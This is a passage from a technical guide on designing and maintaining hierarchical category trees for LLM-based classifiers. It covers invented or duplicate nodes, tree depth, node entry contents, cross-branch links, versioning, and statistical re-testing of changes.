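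| System | Llama 3.3 70B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 72.7 | 84.7 |
| Flat list of lessons, model selects | 74.9 | 88.0 |
| GROVE with similarity search | 75.4 | 88.5 |
| GROVE without conditions of use | 79.2 | 90.1 |
| GROVE without validation | 81.4 | 90.7 |
| GROVE | 84.7 | 91.3 |

With Llama, the conditions of use added about ten repairs and validation added about six. With o3-mini, the conditions added about two and validation about one, which could easily be chance. Letting the model open branches, rather than searching by similarity, helped most with both models. Bai and Ren did not test GROVE's validated lessons in a flat list, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the hierarchy and how much from better lessons.

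A language model also rated whether each of Llama's answers relied on the retrieved lessons or was supported by them. The rating was positive for 53.9% of GROVE's answers, compared with 36.8% for the flat list. If the rated answers are the same ones as in the table, at least 30% of the cases had a correct repair but a negative rating. The rating also does not separate answers that the lessons influenced from answers that they only support.

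Most classification tasks have no equivalent of GROVE's verification tool, because a program can't test a diagnosis code the way it can test a repaired circuit. A developer who wants to learn a disease or complaint tree from cases would have to test each new node on reliably labelled examples.

### Invented nodes that look official

A model that builds a tree can invent a category, just as a classifier can invent a label. Once the category is in the tree, it passes every safeguard. Constrained decoding permits it, a lookup finds it, and a reviewer sees a definition and a tidy path. As the previous section explained, the classifier may not detect the mistake either.

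*SC-Taxo* (Cai, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such nodes arise when a model sorts scientific papers into topics. In one example, a model dividing up "Supervised Learning" read an abstract that called support vector machines, a common algorithm, "a mathematical concept", and created the category "Mathematical Concepts" instead of one for the algorithm. Other trees had "Python Code" next to an image recognition algorithm, or contained categories with no papers.

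Their system, SC-Taxo, first groups the papers by similarity and separately has a language model suggest topics. It then combines the two in four rounds:

1. It drops topics whose papers are scattered across many groups.
2. It names each group after a topic that is common among its papers.
3. It revises each name using the group's papers, the parent's name and the name of the whole tree.
4. It asks the model for missing siblings that don't overlap with the existing ones.

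Finally, a model scores the topics and the program removes weak or redundant ones. SC-Taxo scored 28.7 out of 100 for similarity to trees made by experts, and the best alternative scored 23.8. Without the final filter, SC-Taxo scored 24.5. Its trees are still far from the experts' trees, and Cai and colleagues did not count the invented nodes that remained. The fourth round could introduce more invented nodes, since it comes after the check against the papers.

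Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives a way to count invented nodes when an authoritative tree exists. Structural hallucination is a distortion of how knowledge is organised, which can occur even when the individual statements are plausible. One of the measures is:

fabrication rate = nodes in the model's version that are not in the reference ÷ all nodes in the model's version

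Boudourides had GPT-4.1 mini reconstruct 30 entries of the 1911 edition of *Roget's Thesaurus* from memory. Of the 1,066 nodes it produced, 1,005 were not in the reference graph for those entries, a fabrication rate of 94.3%. The two networks still had a similar shape, with 28 and 29 clusters, so good organisation is not evidence that a tree's contents are genuine.

The 94.3% comes from a small model that had no access to the book, and the study counted a sensible modern synonym as a fabrication if it was not in the 1911 text, so the figure is not a general error rate for model-built trees. The study's proposal is more useful. It suggests comparing generated data with a trusted source before adding them to a catalogue, and sending large deviations to a person. This works for a revised official tree, but a tree learned from private cases has no trusted source to compare with, so someone has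 to trace each node back to the cases that justify it.

Duplicates are easier to overlook because both nodes are real concepts. *ReLTEx* (2026) describes a system that added "TattooStudio" to a tree that already had "TattooParlor". A classifier would then split tattoo businesses between two labels. Human reviewers also rejected sensible concepts that the system had placed under the wrong parent. *TaxoBench* (2026), an analysis of 1,000 model-made trees, also lists missing core topics and sibling nodes that follow inconsistent principles.

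Even without obvious errors, the tree depends on which model builds it. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) compared the codebooks, or sets of categories, that eight models built from the same sample of interviews on each of six themes. GPT-4.1 created an average of 15 categories per theme, and DeepSeek v4-pro 25. Claude Opus 4.8 divided comments about workload into five categories, and GPT-4.1 into three. Each model built only one codebook per theme, so some of the variation may be chance, and no human judged which codebook was best. A developer can still use such differences to find distinctions that an expert should review.

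### Depth against breadth

A deeper tree gives the model shorter lists but, as calculated earlier, lowers recall. If N leaves are spread evenly over d levels, each node has about N^(1/d) children. For the 73,000 assignable codes in ICD-10-CM, that means:

| Levels | Choices at each step | Entries read on one path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 270 | 540 |
| 3 | 42 | 125 |
| 5 | 9 | 47 |

Modern models can read long lists, so a developer can start a new tree with few levels and add one only where a list no longer fits the prompt or the model confuses its entries. The exact number of levels may matter little. Ma and colleagues tried four, five and six levels for their tree of relations and found only small differences, with five working best.

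Each level should also help the classifier decide. To that end, *HalluPeer* (2026) gives each concept one place in its tree of errors in peer reviews, merges near-synonyms, keeps every child entirely within its parent, and removes any child that adds nothing to its parent. A developer can't remove a level from an official tree but can skip it in the prompt by showing a node's grandchildren instead of its children.

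### What each node should contain

A name and a one-line definition are rarely enough to separate a category from its neighbours. A useful entry has:

- a permanent identifier, a name and common synonyms, so that a search can find it
- a definition and the conditions for using it
- exclusions, with the label to use instead
- the categories it is most easily confused with, and how to tell them apart
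- an example and a borderline case
- the source of each rule and the dates when it applies

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) explains that inclusion rules define the clear cases, exclusions keep a category from overlapping with others, and borderline cases guide the model when the text is ambiguous. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) describes codebooks with similar entries, which the researchers refined in two trial rounds. When several models repeatedly chose "Other", the researchers took this as a sign of a missing category and added new ones.

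A category's name needs care because it may affect a model's classifications more than the definition does. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* tested this by attaching each definition to a different category's name. On three sets of political texts, Mistral 7B classified 3% to 13% of texts according to the new definitions and 21% to 56% according to the names' original meanings. Stronger models may follow the definitions more often. Still, if a category's meaning changes substantially, giving it a new name is safer than keeping the old name and changing only the definition.

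### When a rule needs a link across branches

If an exclusion points to a sibling, a note in the entry is usually enough, because a model going down the tree is shown both options together. If it points to another branch, the program needs a link to the other node. Without one, the note rules out the current label, but the model isn't shown the right one. For example, a link from J00 (common cold) to J30 (allergic rhinitis) lets the program display the J30 entry as soon as J00 becomes a candidate.

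Other rules, such as those that require a second code or give one diagnosis priority over another, also need links. Each link should have a labeled type, because "use instead" and "use as well" lead to opposite results. The links should be separate from the parent-child structure, so that each label has only one path in the tree.

Too many cross-links would turn the tree into a general graph. Bai and Ren chose a tree because debugging works by ruling out branches, and they argue that a dense graph makes it harder to control when a piece of knowledge applies. They acknowledge that graphs may suit tasks with many kinds of relations. For a classifier, a reasonable compromise is to add a cross-link only where a written rule requires one.

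### Version numbers and re-testing

Each edition of the tree needs a version number, and the system should store that number with every label it assigns. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a code was wrong or followed an older rule. Each node also needs dates showing when it was valid, so that an old back pain record keeps the code M54.5 and a newer one gets one of the codes that replaced it. A program can't convert the old code automatically, because the right replacement depends on what the record says.

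The developer should retire old nodes instead of deleting them, as GROVE can, and exclude them from new assignments. The search index, the trie and the final check must switch to the new edition together. If only the index changes, the search may return a code that the trie blocks.

When the tree changes, worked examples and training data have to change as well. In the test with exchanged definitions, fine-tuning on the original labels made models keep to the old meanings 5 to 29 percentage points more often. Relabelling the examples in the prompt to match the new definitions made models follow those definitions considerably more often. A classifier that retrieves past cases can therefore keep applying an old rule after the tree has changed.

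After each change, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same labelled inputs, with the same model and settings. If the change affects the correct answers, an expert must first update the labels, as Gan and colleagues did for the 2025 medical guidelines. Expert labelling is often the main burden of maintenance. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) notes that evaluating codebooks written with a model's help requires expert labels for several versions.

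*LLM-as-classifier* (2025) recommends McNemar's test for deciding whether to accept a change to a classifier's prompt, and the same test suits a change to the tree. It ignores the inputs on which both versions are right or both are wrong. If the new version fixes c answers and spoils b, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05. If a revised tree fixes 30 of 500 answers and spoils 14, the statistic is 16² / 44 = 5.8, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer should still read the 14 spoiled answers, because they may all come from one misplaced node.

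It helps to make one change at a time, as Tai and Li do. They record the old wording, the new wording, the reason and the expected effect, then test each version on documents they didn't use for the revision. Some of their changes helped one model but not another, so replacing the model is also a reason to retest the tree.
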